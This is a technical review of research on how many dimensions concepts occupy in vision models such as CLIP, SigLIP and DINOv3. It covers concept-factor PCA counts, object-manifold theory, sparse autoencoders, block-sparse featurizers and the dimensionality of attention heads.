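Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) counted the components for 17 named concepts in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They began by asking, in theory, what a model's activations must look like for linear classifiers to work on every combination of concepts. For example, a classifier for "person" should work on images of cats sitting on people and of people sitting on cats, even if the model has seen many of the first and none of the second.

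They set three requirements. The classifiers must be able to predict every combination of values. Classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations must be correct on all combinations. Their predicted probabilities must not depend on which subset was used. For concepts with two values, and classifiers trained by gradient descent on a standard loss, they prove that each activation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the difference between a concept's two vectors must be orthogonal to the difference for every other concept. The proof doesn't limit how many directions a concept with more than two values may occupy, so they measured that in existing models.

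The images came from three collections with known values for each concept:

| Collection | Images | Concepts and number of values |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal, rendered animals in scenes | 39,168 | background 64, character 68, size 3, texture 3 |
| dSprites, flat shapes | 180,000 | colour 10, shape 3, size 6, orientation 10, horizontal position 10, vertical position 10 |
| MPI3D, photographs of an object on a robot arm | 64,800 | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, horizontal axis 10, vertical axis 10 |

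In each collection, the number of images equals the product of the number of values for each factor, so there is one image for every combination. The average for "large" in PUG-Animal therefore includes every character, background and texture equally often, and none of these can distort it.

Uselis and colleagues ran more than two dozen models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, whose activations have 384 to 1,280 coordinates. They used the final vector for the whole image, which CLIP and SigLIP compare with captions. For each concept, they computed the concept factors, ran PCA on them and counted the components needed to explain 95 per cent of their variance.

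Ordered concepts such as size and position needed at most four components, and often only one or two. The table gives results for a Large model from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. It also gives the highest possible count, which is $n - 1$ because $n$ averages span at most that many dimensions.

| Concept | Values | Highest possible | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites size | 6 | 5 | 1 |
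| dSprites orientation | 10 | 9 | at most 2 |
| dSprites vertical position | 10 | 9 | at most 2 |
| MPI3D vertical axis | 10 | 9 | 4 |

In this model, the averages for size and vertical position lie close to a line, and those for orientation form a gently curved path in a plane. DINOv3, trained without captions, gave similar or lower component counts on dSprites. For PUG-Animal, the cumulative variance curves for CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 almost coincide for each concept.

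Concepts made up of separate categories needed more components. Uselis and colleagues suggest that such a concept may combine several attributes. Two animals can differ in body shape, colour and fur, for example, whereas two sizes differ in one respect. The 64 backgrounds and 68 characters are concepts of this kind. Their averages could span up to 63 and 67 dimensions, and if the averages were unrelated vectors of equal length, capturing 95 per cent of the variance would take 60 and 64 components. Uselis and colleagues describe these sets as higher in rank, which makes plots of two concepts against each other less informative, but they don't call them full rank. Their general statement that one or two components typically capture at least 95 per cent of the variance can therefore apply only to the simpler concepts.

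Six of the 17 concepts, including size and texture in PUG-Animal, have only two or three values, so their low counts carry little information. The concepts with six or ten values are a better test. For example, the count for six sizes is one, well below the maximum of five.

Even that count may partly reflect the images. In dSprites, the average for each size covers 100 positions of the shape, which blurs its outline. If we averaged the raw pixels in the same way, the six averaged images would differ mainly in brightness, so one or two components would probably capture most of their variance. An untrained network could also need only a few components for this reason. The near-identical curves from different models are as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that training leads models to the same geometry.

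Uselis and colleagues don't mention running the dimension test on an untrained network, so a further experiment is needed to show whether training causes the low counts. In their other tests, they used a randomly initialised OpenCLIP model as a comparison, and it scored low both on how well sums of factors describe the activations and on accuracy for unseen combinations.

Training seems to affect the angles between concepts. Uselis and colleagues measured the absolute cosine between pairs of concept factors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.09 to 0.12 across different concepts in trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one. Within a concept, it averaged 0.53 to 0.55 in trained models. Random directions would average 0.64 in a plane and 0.5 in three dimensions, so the typical concept appears to spread its values over two or three dimensions, although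 the within-concept average mixes ordered concepts with categories.

### What the averages leave out

Concept factors keep only the typical effect of each value. To see how much of the activations they capture, Uselis and colleagues rebuilt each activation as the overall mean plus one factor per concept and computed

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{squared distance of the activations from their mean}}$$

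An $R^2$ of 1 means that the sums reproduce the activations exactly. Before computing it, they projected the activations onto the directions that trained linear probes use to read the concepts, which removes information unrelated to the labelled concepts. They also whitened the data, rescaling every direction to the same variance. Without whitening, a single strong concept can keep $R^2$ high even if the sums fail for all the others. In one of their invented examples, the activations hold no information about the second of two concepts, but $R^2$ is 0.991 without whitening and 0.564 with it.

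The trained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. About half of the trained models' whitened variation is therefore not a sum of separate concept effects. Because each combination has only one image, nearly all of this remainder must come from interactions, where the effect of one concept depends on the values of the others. A count of one component for size therefore describes only the shift that all contexts share, and enlarging an object may also move individual activations in other directions.

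Uselis and colleagues found that the remainder in a CLIP and a SigLIP 2 model was spread over many components, with none dominant. Whitening makes such a result more likely because it sets the total variance in every direction to 1, so the remainder's variance can't exceed 1 in any direction. The same test on unwhitened activations would show whether the interactions are also spread out at their original scale.

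### How many dimensions several concepts need together

Models have to fit many concepts into a limited number of coordinates, which Uselis and colleagues offer as a reason for low counts. They derive two lower limits on the width of an activation for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each.

If linear probes must merely pick the right value of every concept in every combination, the width must be at least $k$. The proof keeps two values of each concept, which leaves $2^k$ combinations. The boundary between a concept's two values is a flat surface, a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, and the $k$ boundaries together must cut the space into at least $2^k$ regions. In $d$ dimensions they can produce at most

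$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d$ is less than $k$. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, and three two-valued concepts have eight combinations.

A width of exactly $k$ is also enough, however many values each concept has. Each concept gets its own axis, with its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probe for value $j$ then computes $2jc - j^2$, where $c$ is the true position on the axis. This equals $c^2 - (j - c)^2$, so it is largest when $j = c$, but by only 1 over the neighbouring values. If the true value is 4, the probes for 3, 4 and 5 give 15, 16 and 15, and the probe for 10 gives −20.

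The second limit applies if every probe may give only two scores, a high one when its value is present and a low one otherwise. The width must then be at least $1 + k(n-1)$, which is the number of independent patterns in the probes' scores across all combinations. The $n$ probes of one concept always give one high score and $n - 1$ low ones, so their scores add up to the same constant for every image and every concept. Each concept therefore contributes $n - 1$ independent patterns, and all concepts share one constant pattern.

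Seven concepts with ten values each need at least 7 dimensions in the first case, where each concept takes up one direction, and at least 64 in the second, where each takes up all nine directions that ten values can span. The single component for six dSprites sizes resembles the arrangement along an axis, and the four components for MPI3D's vertical axis fall between the two extremes.

The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training loss. Uselis and colleagues optimised vectors and probes directly, without images or a network, to find the fewest dimensions that allowed 99 per cent accuracy. A loss that makes the values of a concept compete, similar to CLIP's, needed close to $k$ dimensions. A loss that scores each value separately, similar to SigLIP's, often needed about $2k$. Forcing all vectors to have the same length added roughly one dimension.

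Lack of space can't by itself explain the low counts in the pretrained models. When concepts have different numbers of values, the two-score limit is one plus the sum of $n_i - 1$ over the concepts. This gives 135 dimensions for PUG-Animal, 44 for dSprites and 34 for MPI3D, all well below the narrowest model's 384 coordinates. If lack of space does force these concepts into few directions, it must be because the models also represent many other things.

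### Variation within an object class

The activations of the 576 images of one PUG-Animal character form a cloud around their average. If concept effects were additive, this cloud could extend in up to 67 directions, 63 from the backgrounds and two each from size and texture. Neuroscientists call such a cloud an object manifold. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the collection of responses to one object under varying conditions. The manifold's dimension measures the variation that concept factors average away.

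Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, review a theory that defines this dimension by how hard the manifolds are to separate. Each class is randomly assigned to one of two groups, and the groups are separated by the flat boundary with the widest margin. Each class contributes at most one anchor point, a point that helps fix the boundary's position. A class's anchor point moves when the random grouping changes. The manifold dimension $D_M$ describes how many directions the anchor points spread over, and the radius $R_M$ describes how far they spread relative to the distance between class centres.

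When the manifolds have many dimensions and lie in unrelated positions, the number of classes that a boundary can separate, per coordinate, is approximately

$$\alpha_C = \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}$$

More classes fit when each has a lower dimension. With 768 coordinates and a radius of 1, about 77 classes fit if each has dimension 20, and about 38 fit if each has dimension 40.

The manifold dimension isn't a variance count, even for simple shapes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) confirmed that the measure follows the true dimension of round clouds with two to ten dimensions. For elliptical clouds, the formulas in *Learning Efficient Coding of Natural Images with Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations* (2023) amount to a participation ratio of the square roots of the eigenvalues:

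$$D_M = \frac{\left(\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

For the eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ordinary participation ratio is 2.2. Computing it from their square roots, which gives the small components more influence, raises it to about 3.5.

Fewer dimensions aren't always better. Li and colleagues also describe a theory of learning a new class from $m$ examples, in which a classifier averages the examples of each class and assigns a new image to the nearest average. Here the relevant dimension $D$ is the ordinary participation ratio of the class's cloud. If two classes have equally large clouds that don't extend along the line between their centres, the main term of the theory is

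$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^2 \sqrt{mD}$$

where $\Delta^2$ is the squared distance between the centres divided by the variance of a cloud. Suppose $\Delta^2$ is 0.5 and there is one example per class. With 16 dimensions the ratio is 1, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16 per cent. With 64 dimensions the ratio is 2 and the error falls to about 2 per cent. In a cloud with more dimensions, the peculiarities of the example and of the new image are less likely to line up and mislead the classifier.

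The choice of measure also affects how dimension appears to change through a network. Li and colleagues report that the anchor-point dimension falls through the layers of ResNet, a convolutional network, most steeply near the end. The participation ratio of its object manifolds rises sharply at first and falls only in the later layers. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) attributes differences in few-shot accuracy between most network layers to an increase in dimension, and those between regions of the human visual cortex to the distance between class centres.

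Sample size affects these measurements too. For GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) found effective dimensions close to $2 \log m$ at every layer, where $m$ is the number of images per class. With natural logarithms, that is about 9 for 100 images and 14 for 1,000. The paper raises the possibility that the number of images, rather than the network, determined the result. These figures also come from convolutional networks, so they don't establish the dimension of an object class in a vision transformer.

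## Finding concept subspaces without labels

A researcher needs images labelled by size to average the activations for small, medium and large objects. Without labels, the researcher must work out which directions belong to the same concept before counting them, so the count depends on how the method groups directions.

### Clustering activations

Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a linear subspace, and they proposed multi-dimensional concept discovery as an early method for finding such subspaces. It collects the activation vectors from every position in a chosen set of images and clusters them. Most clustering methods group vectors that lie close together, but two vectors in the same subspace can be far apart. The method therefore uses sparse subspace clustering, which tries to write each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible, then groups vectors that appear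 in one another's combinations. If the vectors lie on two lines through the origin, for example, each is a multiple of any other on its own line but of none on the other line. PCA on each cluster then gives the directions of the concept subspace, and a standard rule for estimating dimension determines how many components to keep.

To decide how many concepts a class needs, Vielhaben and colleagues look at the weight vector $w$ with which the last layer computes the class score. Part of $w$ lies in the span of the concept subspaces, and the rest, $w^\perp$, is perpendicular to all of them. The completeness score is the share of the squared length inside the span:

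$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

They chose the number of concepts so that $\eta$ reached 0.5. In a version of ResNet-50 with 2,048 coordinates, this took an average of 4.8 concepts with 44.2 dimensions each, across ten ImageNet classes. When they treated every principal component of the pooled vectors as a separate concept, it took 146.7. The subspaces give a much shorter list of concepts but not fewer directions, since 4.8 × 44.2 is about 212. (A random subspace of that size would hold only about 10 per cent of a weight vector.)

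They also tested the method with the concept subspaces forced to be orthogonal. They erased each concept's image regions, starting with the most relevant concept, and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. With orthogonal subspaces, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was erased, because that concept covered almost everything relevant, such as a dog's head and fur together. Without the constraint, the method separated the head from the fur. Related concepts may therefore share directions, and adding up their component counts would then count some directions twice.

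Vielhaben and colleagues applied the method to one vision transformer, Swin, which averages its patch tokens before classifying. Five concepts gave a completeness of 0.84 for the station wagon class, compared with 0.89 for an older ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the version above. Completeness depends on the combined size of the subspaces, so these scores don't show how many dimensions each concept has.

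The 44 dimensions are far more than the one to four components needed for ordered concepts such as size and position in labelled averages. One likely reason is that clustering puts each vector in a single cluster. A patch of shaded fur on the left of an image carries information about fur, shade and position. If these took three, three and two dimensions, a cluster of fur patches could span all eight, and PCA would assign them all to "fur".

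### How single directions split a concept

A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it describes each activation as a sum of several dictionary directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. The fur, the shade and the position can each have their own direction. The DINOv2 dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained for *Into the Rabbit Hull* reproduced more than 88 per cent of the variance with eight directions per token.

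The autoencoder can split a concept that needs more than one direction into several. Suppose again that a network stores the direction of the light as a point on a circle, and that the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time to represent it. Each direction can then approximate a short arc of the circle. Four evenly spaced directions capture about 82 per cent of the variance, and eight capture about 95 per cent. With eight, a researcher who looked through the dictionary would find eight apparently separate concepts, such as "light from the upper left", where PCA would find two components.

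The autoencoder could also reproduce the circle exactly with four directions, one for each end of the two axes, by using two at a time. Splitting the circle into arcs needs only one active direction at a time, so a tight limit on active directions favours arcs.

Position in DINOv2 is a similar case. It fills only a plane in the final layers, but Fel and colleagues found three dictionary directions that fire across the whole dataset and encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Left and right need separate directions because the dictionary's coefficients can't be negative. The number of dictionary directions that respond to a concept is thus a poor estimate of its dimension.

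### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced the single directions with blocks of $b$ directions and called the resulting networks block-sparse featurizers. They assumed that an activation is a sum of contributions from a few concepts, and that each contribution lies on a possibly curved surface inside a $b$-dimensional subspace. This is a stronger assumption than low intrinsic dimension, because a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions.

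Let the columns of $D_g$ be the directions of block $g$, and let $z_g$ hold the $b$ coordinates of the activation in that block. The ideal code minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert h - \sum_g D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \neq 0)$$

The penalty applies to the number of concepts in use and not to the number of coordinates within each. Fel and colleagues derive it from a simple probability model. Each concept is present with probability $\pi$, its coordinates are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$, and the activation has random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code under this model has

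$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(R, b)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(R,b)$ is the volume of the ball. With $\pi = 0.01$ and $R = 2$, a single direction costs about $6.0\,\sigma^2$ and a block of three about $8.1\,\sigma^2$, while three separate directions cost $17.9\,\sigma^2$. A block is therefore cheaper whenever the three directions tend to occur together.

Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they trained three approximate versions. The Grassmannian version is the easiest to follow:

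1. For each block, it measures the activation along $b$ perpendicular directions, $z_g = \gamma D_g^\top h$, where $\gamma$ is a learned number that all blocks share.
2. It computes the length of each block's coordinate vector, $\lVert z_g \rVert$.
3. It keeps a fixed number of blocks with the largest lengths and sets all coordinates in the others to zero.
4. It adds up the contributions $D_g z_g$ of the remaining blocks. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the activation.

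The vanilla version learns separate directions for measuring and rebuilding. The Group Lasso version shortens every coordinate vector by a learned amount, which reduces the short ones to zero, so the number of active blocks can vary between tokens.

Choosing blocks by length keeps the parts of a concept together. Suppose one block has coordinates (3, 4) and another has (4.5, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4.5, so the featurizer keeps the first block if it can keep only one. An autoencoder that picked the two largest single coordinates would keep the 4.5 and the 4 but drop the 3, splitting the first block. Rotating a block's directions within their subspace also leaves its length unchanged, so the selection depends only on the subspace.

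For the same reason, the individual directions in a block have no particular meaning. Fel and colleagues therefore run PCA on the block's contributions from all the tokens where it is active. The length of the coordinate vector indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the principal components describe how it varies.

### A test with known concepts

Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on artificial data in which they knew every concept. They made 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight segments, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and disks, which occupied two or three dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four concepts chosen at random. They matched each concept to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the concept's contribution that one block reproduced.

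The three featurizers reached an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 possible with the true subspaces. A standard sparse autoencoder reached about 0.53. Its score counts only the best-fitting directions for each concept, up to the number of dimensions the concept has. If the autoencoder covers a circle, which spans two dimensions, with eight directions, only two of them count. The low score therefore reflects how the autoencoder splits concepts across many directions, and it may still reconstruct the data well overall.

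The data also follow the model that the featurizers are based on, and Fel and colleagues report each method at its best settings. The test shows that the featurizers can find such subspaces where they exist, but it does not show that real activations contain them.

In the same test, a mixture model that assigns each activation to one subspace reached only 0.38. It reached 0.88 when Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but let each activation be a sum of vectors from several of them. This difference supports the explanation for the 44-dimensional clusters.

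### Choosing the size of a block

Real activations come without ground-truth concepts to compare with, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose the block size because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues instead looked for the size that gives the shortest description of the activations. They trained 288 featurizers on the last-layer patch tokens of a Base-sized DINOv3, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions, and estimated how many bits it would take to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total is the number of bits needed to encode which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the error that the blocks leave, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary.

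There are $\binom{1000}{10}$ ways to choose which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active, so specifying one selection takes $\log_2 \binom{1000}{10}$, or about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, a standard autoencoder with the same directions would have 30 of 3,000 active, and specifying those takes about 239 bits. Both codes also include 30 coordinates, so the block code is about 161 bits shorter, provided that the directions occur in threes.

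The description was shortest with blocks of two to four directions for the Grassmannian version and one to three for the vanilla version, so single directions were sometimes best in the vanilla version. The Group Lasso version tolerated larger blocks. Fel and colleagues caution that description length changes little near the best block size, and that the benefit of grouping is more reliable than any exact size.

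Their comparison also gives larger blocks more directions in total. Each curve fixes the number of blocks and the number of active blocks while $b$ increases, so going from one direction per block to three triples both the dictionary size and the number of active directions. Identifying the active blocks takes the same amount of information along the curve, so the minimum is where a further reduction in error no longer outweighs the extra coordinates and the larger dictionary.

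The main result allows an error of 20 per cent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.8$). Fel and colleagues chose this level by measuring how error affected performance on a few tasks. They rounded every coordinate of the activations to increasingly coarse steps, then passed the result to linear probes trained on the original activations. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to retain 95 per cent of its accuracy.

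These limits come from rounding, so they don't justify keeping only the components that explain 80 per cent of the variance. Rounding adds a small error in every direction, and a probe can often still detect a weak signal despite it, whereas dropping a component removes all variation along it. In the ruler-shaped cloud, for instance, dropping the third component left 99 per cent of the variance but no information about the light.

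### How many dimensions the blocks use

A featurizer can use some of a block's directions more than others. To measure how evenly the directions are used, Fel and colleagues computed each block's stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. They used the block's coordinates on the tokens where it is active. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, near three, even when the blocks had 16 directions. They conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

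Their other measures give larger numbers. With blocks of 16 directions, the entropy-based effective rank was about ten dimensions (60 to 66 per cent of the block size) in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, and slightly under three (about 17 per cent) in the Group Lasso version.

A stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 10 can describe similar blocks. Suppose a block varies along 16 directions, with one carrying a third of the variance and the other 15 sharing the rest equally. The stable rank is 3, the entropy-based rank is about 11.5, and it takes 15 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance. So an average stable rank of 3 doesn't mean three components are enough to rebuild a typical block. Averages can also hide differences between blocks, since some may vary along one direction and others along many.

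The count may also include directions for more than one concept. Because training reduces the error, it could fill a block's spare directions with a second concept that often occurs with the first. The Group Lasso version, which penalises the length of the coordinates, appears less prone to this but has a larger error.

### What the blocks respond to

In one DINOv3 block, the contributions vary smoothly from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets. To test such correspondences more systematically, Fel and colleagues searched for the single block that best detected each ImageNet class. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of class members found. Blocks scored higher than single directions however many blocks were active, and larger blocks scored higher still. Some of this gain is expected, though, because they used labelled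 images to choose the best direction within each block, a choice that doesn't exist for a single direction.

Blocks also gave more coherent maps. With 64 active blocks per token, the activity of four-direction blocks varied about a fifth as much between neighbouring patches as that of single directions.

The clearest link between blocks and a physical property comes from rendered images. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, with the sun at different heights and positions around each one. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object and another tracked the amount of cast shadow, and both were active for all twelve models. The length of the first block's coordinate vector followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

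This is good evidence that the blocks represent lighting independently of the object, although picking the best matches from thousands of blocks makes some agreement likely by chance. It is weaker evidence about how many dimensions lighting needs, because Fel and colleagues chose to give each block three directions, and one direction might be enough to represent brightness, which is a single quantity.

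Lighting information may also lie outside the patch tokens. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reported hundreds of dictionary directions in DINOv2 that are active only on the registers, and some of them respond to lighting style or motion blur. Only one direction was exclusive to the class token. A search restricted to patch tokens would miss all of these directions.

Fel and colleagues also trained a featurizer on SDXL, an image generator. They prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel several times, each time holding the pretzel block at a different value it had taken on real activations. The pictures showed different kinds of pretzel. The values lay on a curved surface, so moving in a fixed direction would soon have left the surface.

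### One orientation, many directions

Fel and colleagues used InceptionV1, a convolutional network, to study a concept with a single known underlying variable, the orientation of a curve. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the network that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. A sparse autoencoder had later revealed more narrow detectors, which filled most of the gaps between these ranges. Fel and colleagues found that one block of 16 directions covered all the orientations.

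They then presented curves at every angle $\theta$ from 0° to 360° to the network and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic contains $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the second $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and so on. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. Each harmonic traces a loop in a plane, so three harmonics can span six dimensions even though only $\theta$ changes.

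If the loops are circular and their planes perpendicular, the intrinsic dimension is 1, the stable rank is about 3.4, and the participation ratio is about 5. Explaining 95 per cent of the variance takes eight components, because the fourth harmonic holds another 7 per cent. The average stable rank near 3 in DINOv3 could therefore come from concepts with only one underlying variable.

The higher harmonics are probably useful because a detector for a narrow range of orientations needs them. A linear combination of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ can only produce a broad response that rises and falls once around the circle. Fel and colleagues checked that the block had not created the higher harmonics. When they fed it a pure first harmonic plus random noise, the second and third harmonics each accounted for about 0.04 per cent of the variance. In the network's own response to the curves, they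 accounted for 26 and 17 per cent, more than in the block, so the block makes the concept look slightly simpler than it is.

This check confirms that one block can capture a concept that had been split across single-direction features. The correct number of directions wasn't known in advance, so the check can't confirm that the featurizer finds it.

### Convex regions and cones

The coordinates in a block can take any value, but a concept may fill only part of its subspace. This would happen if activations were sums of mixtures of archetypes, as Fel and colleagues propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, because each mixture stays within a convex region.

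They derive this shape from the attention mechanism. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its possible outputs form a convex region. The matrix that follows the head maps this region to another convex region, and the network adds the outputs of all the heads, so the result is a sum of convex regions. The argument covers only the attention output, not the earlier activations and MLP output that the network adds to it. The value vectors also change from image to image, so the argument doesn't show that the same archetypes apply to all images.

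Such a sum has many more corners than dimensions. If the region for animals is a triangle, the one for positions a square and the one for depths a line segment, and they lie in separate subspaces, the sum has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 corners but only 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 dimensions, so PCA would find five components. A block may need one more direction than PCA because it has no separate term for the centre of a region. For example, a triangle whose plane does not pass through the origin has two principal components around its mean, but a block needs three directions to represent it.

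A concept's contributions could also form a cone, meaning that they are sums of a few directions with non-negative coefficients. Different mixtures of the directions would then represent different versions of the concept, and longer vectors would mean that the concept is more strongly present. A sparse autoencoder with non-negative coefficients that divided its directions into blocks would restrict each block to a cone.

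*Structuring Sparsity* argues against requiring coefficients to be non-negative. Fel and colleagues took an existing featurizer with this restriction, allowed negative coefficients and changed how it selected blocks, which raised its score on the artificial data from 0.71 to 0.85. But they had centred every artificial concept on zero, so the contributions pointed in opposite directions by design. A real concept that can be absent or present, but never negative, could still form a cone.

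When a concept's vectors form a cone, the component count is sensitive to centring. Consider vectors of length 1 spread evenly over a flat cone that extends 20° to either side of its axis. If the mean is not subtracted, the axis holds about 96 per cent of the squared length. If it is subtracted, the direction across the cone explains about 99 per cent of the variance. Each analysis suggests a single dimension, but both directions are needed to represent which version of the concept is present and how strongly.

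### Fragmentation from ignoring neighbours

Mencattini and colleagues give a different reason why sparse autoencoders split concepts. A standard autoencoder treats each patch separately, so rearranging an image's patches wouldn't change the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't favor one direction that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered parts of it.

Their Spatial-SAE divides the code for each patch into a smooth part, which the network estimates from the neighbouring patches without seeing the patch itself, and a local part, which describes what is left. The training loss penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbours:

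$$\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is the smooth code of patch $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection. For four patches in a row with equal weights of 1, a direction with coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1 incurs no penalty, while the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 incurs a penalty of 3. A further term encourages neighbouring local codes to differ, which leaves room for edges and small objects.

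On artificial images, Spatial-SAE recovered the true concepts better than standard autoencoders in about 96 per cent of comparisons, averaged over four types of autoencoder. A test on DINOv2 activations compared the F1 score of the best single direction for each labelled class with that of a linear probe for the same class. In one type of autoencoder, Spatial-SAE raised this score from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent of the probe's. But its reconstructions were less accurate, mainly in details that change quickly from patch to patch.

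The maps are smoother partly by design, since the smooth code comes from the neighbours. The artificial data provide a fairer test of the penalty. Mencattini and colleagues used these data to compare the same two-part network with and without the penalty, and adding it improved F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points.

Spatial-SAE still represents each concept with individual directions. If it can merge several directions into one, the original number reflected the training method rather than how many dimensions the concept needed. But this can't explain all fragmentation. A sunlit image has one main direction of light, which its patches already share. The eight autoencoder directions for different arcs of the circle would be active in different images, so comparing neighbouring patches within an image wouldn't lead the autoencoder to merge them.

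Both causes probably contribute, since blocks produced smoother maps without any information about neighbouring patches, and Spatial-SAE reduced fragmentation without blocks. Training block-sparse featurizers with a penalty on differences between neighbouring patches would help separate the two causes. If the stable rank of the blocks stayed near 3, the dimensions would be more likely to belong to the concepts. If it fell, some of the dimensions would have come from treating patches as unrelated.

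## Counting directions inside single attention heads

Sparse autoencoders and block-sparse featurizers have to learn which directions belong together. A transformer's architecture already provides one grouping, because each attention head computes its output separately. If one head mainly processed colour, for example, its output directions could serve as a colour subspace without any clustering.

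### The output as a sum

Since attention layers and MLPs add their results to a token instead of replacing it, the class token after the last layer is its starting value plus all their contributions:

$$Y = X_0 + \sum_h H_h + \sum_j M_j$$

Here $H_h$ is the contribution of one head and $M_j$ is the contribution of one MLP. CLIP then normalises $Y$ and multiplies it by a matrix. For a given image, the normalisation is a fixed scaling and shift, so both operations can act on each term separately. The vector that CLIP compares with captions is therefore also a sum of contributions from heads and MLPs.

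Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to find which terms matter. When they replaced all the MLP terms with their averages over ImageNet, the accuracy of a Large OpenCLIP model fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Replacing the attention terms in all but the last four layers also made little difference. These figures measure only direct contributions, and an early head can still affect the output by changing what later layers receive.

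The sum exists in any transformer of this kind, but only models like CLIP embed captions in the same space as the contributions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the approach to other vision transformers by learning a linear map from their contributions to CLIP's space.

### Why a head can't use more than 64 directions

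A head takes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by two matrices:

$$H = \Big(\sum_i \alpha_i x_i\Big)\, W_V W_O$$

The $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights and the $x_i$ are the normalised tokens, written as rows. In a Large model, the 16 heads of a layer share the width of 1,024 equally, so each head's $W_V$ reduces 1,024 coordinates to 64, and $W_O$ expands them back to 1,024. The head's output is therefore always a combination of the 64 rows of $W_O$, plus a constant. A Base model has 12 heads and a width of 768, which also gives 64 coordinates per head.

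The outputs of one head therefore vary in at most 64 dimensions, however many images a researcher uses. As with concept averages, a count is informative only if it is well below the maximum, so a count of 50 should be compared with 64 rather than 1,024. If the variance were spread evenly over the 64 directions, capturing 99 per cent of it would require all 64.

### How many components the heads use

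In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance in each head's contributions across 80,000 ImageNet images. They did this for five Large models, which were CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (also trained on image-text pairs), DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

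They also estimated the intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ tends to get closer to 1 as the number of dimensions grows. If the points are evenly spread in $d$ dimensions, the average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is $1/d$, so an average of 0.05 indicates 20 dimensions.

The table gives averages over the 16 heads of the first and last layers.

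| Model | Components for 99%, first layer | Components for 99%, last layer | TwoNN, first layer | TwoNN, last layer | Share of first component, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 33 | 60 | 20 | 19 | 9% |
| CLIP | 42 | 60 | 23 | 20 | 9% |
| DINOv2 | 12 | 63 | 11 | 15 | 8% |
| Labelled images | 15 | 62 | 13 | 24 | 11% |
| BLIP | 12 | 50 | 14 | 15 | 14% |

Basile and colleagues describe the heads as low-dimensional, which fits the TwoNN estimates. By the PCA count, though, the last-layer heads of four models use nearly every direction they have. Their variance is still uneven, and the first component holds at least five times the 1.6 per cent it would hold if the variance were spread evenly. In the first layer, the first component holds 39 to 66 per cent, so early heads come much closer to varying in a few directions.

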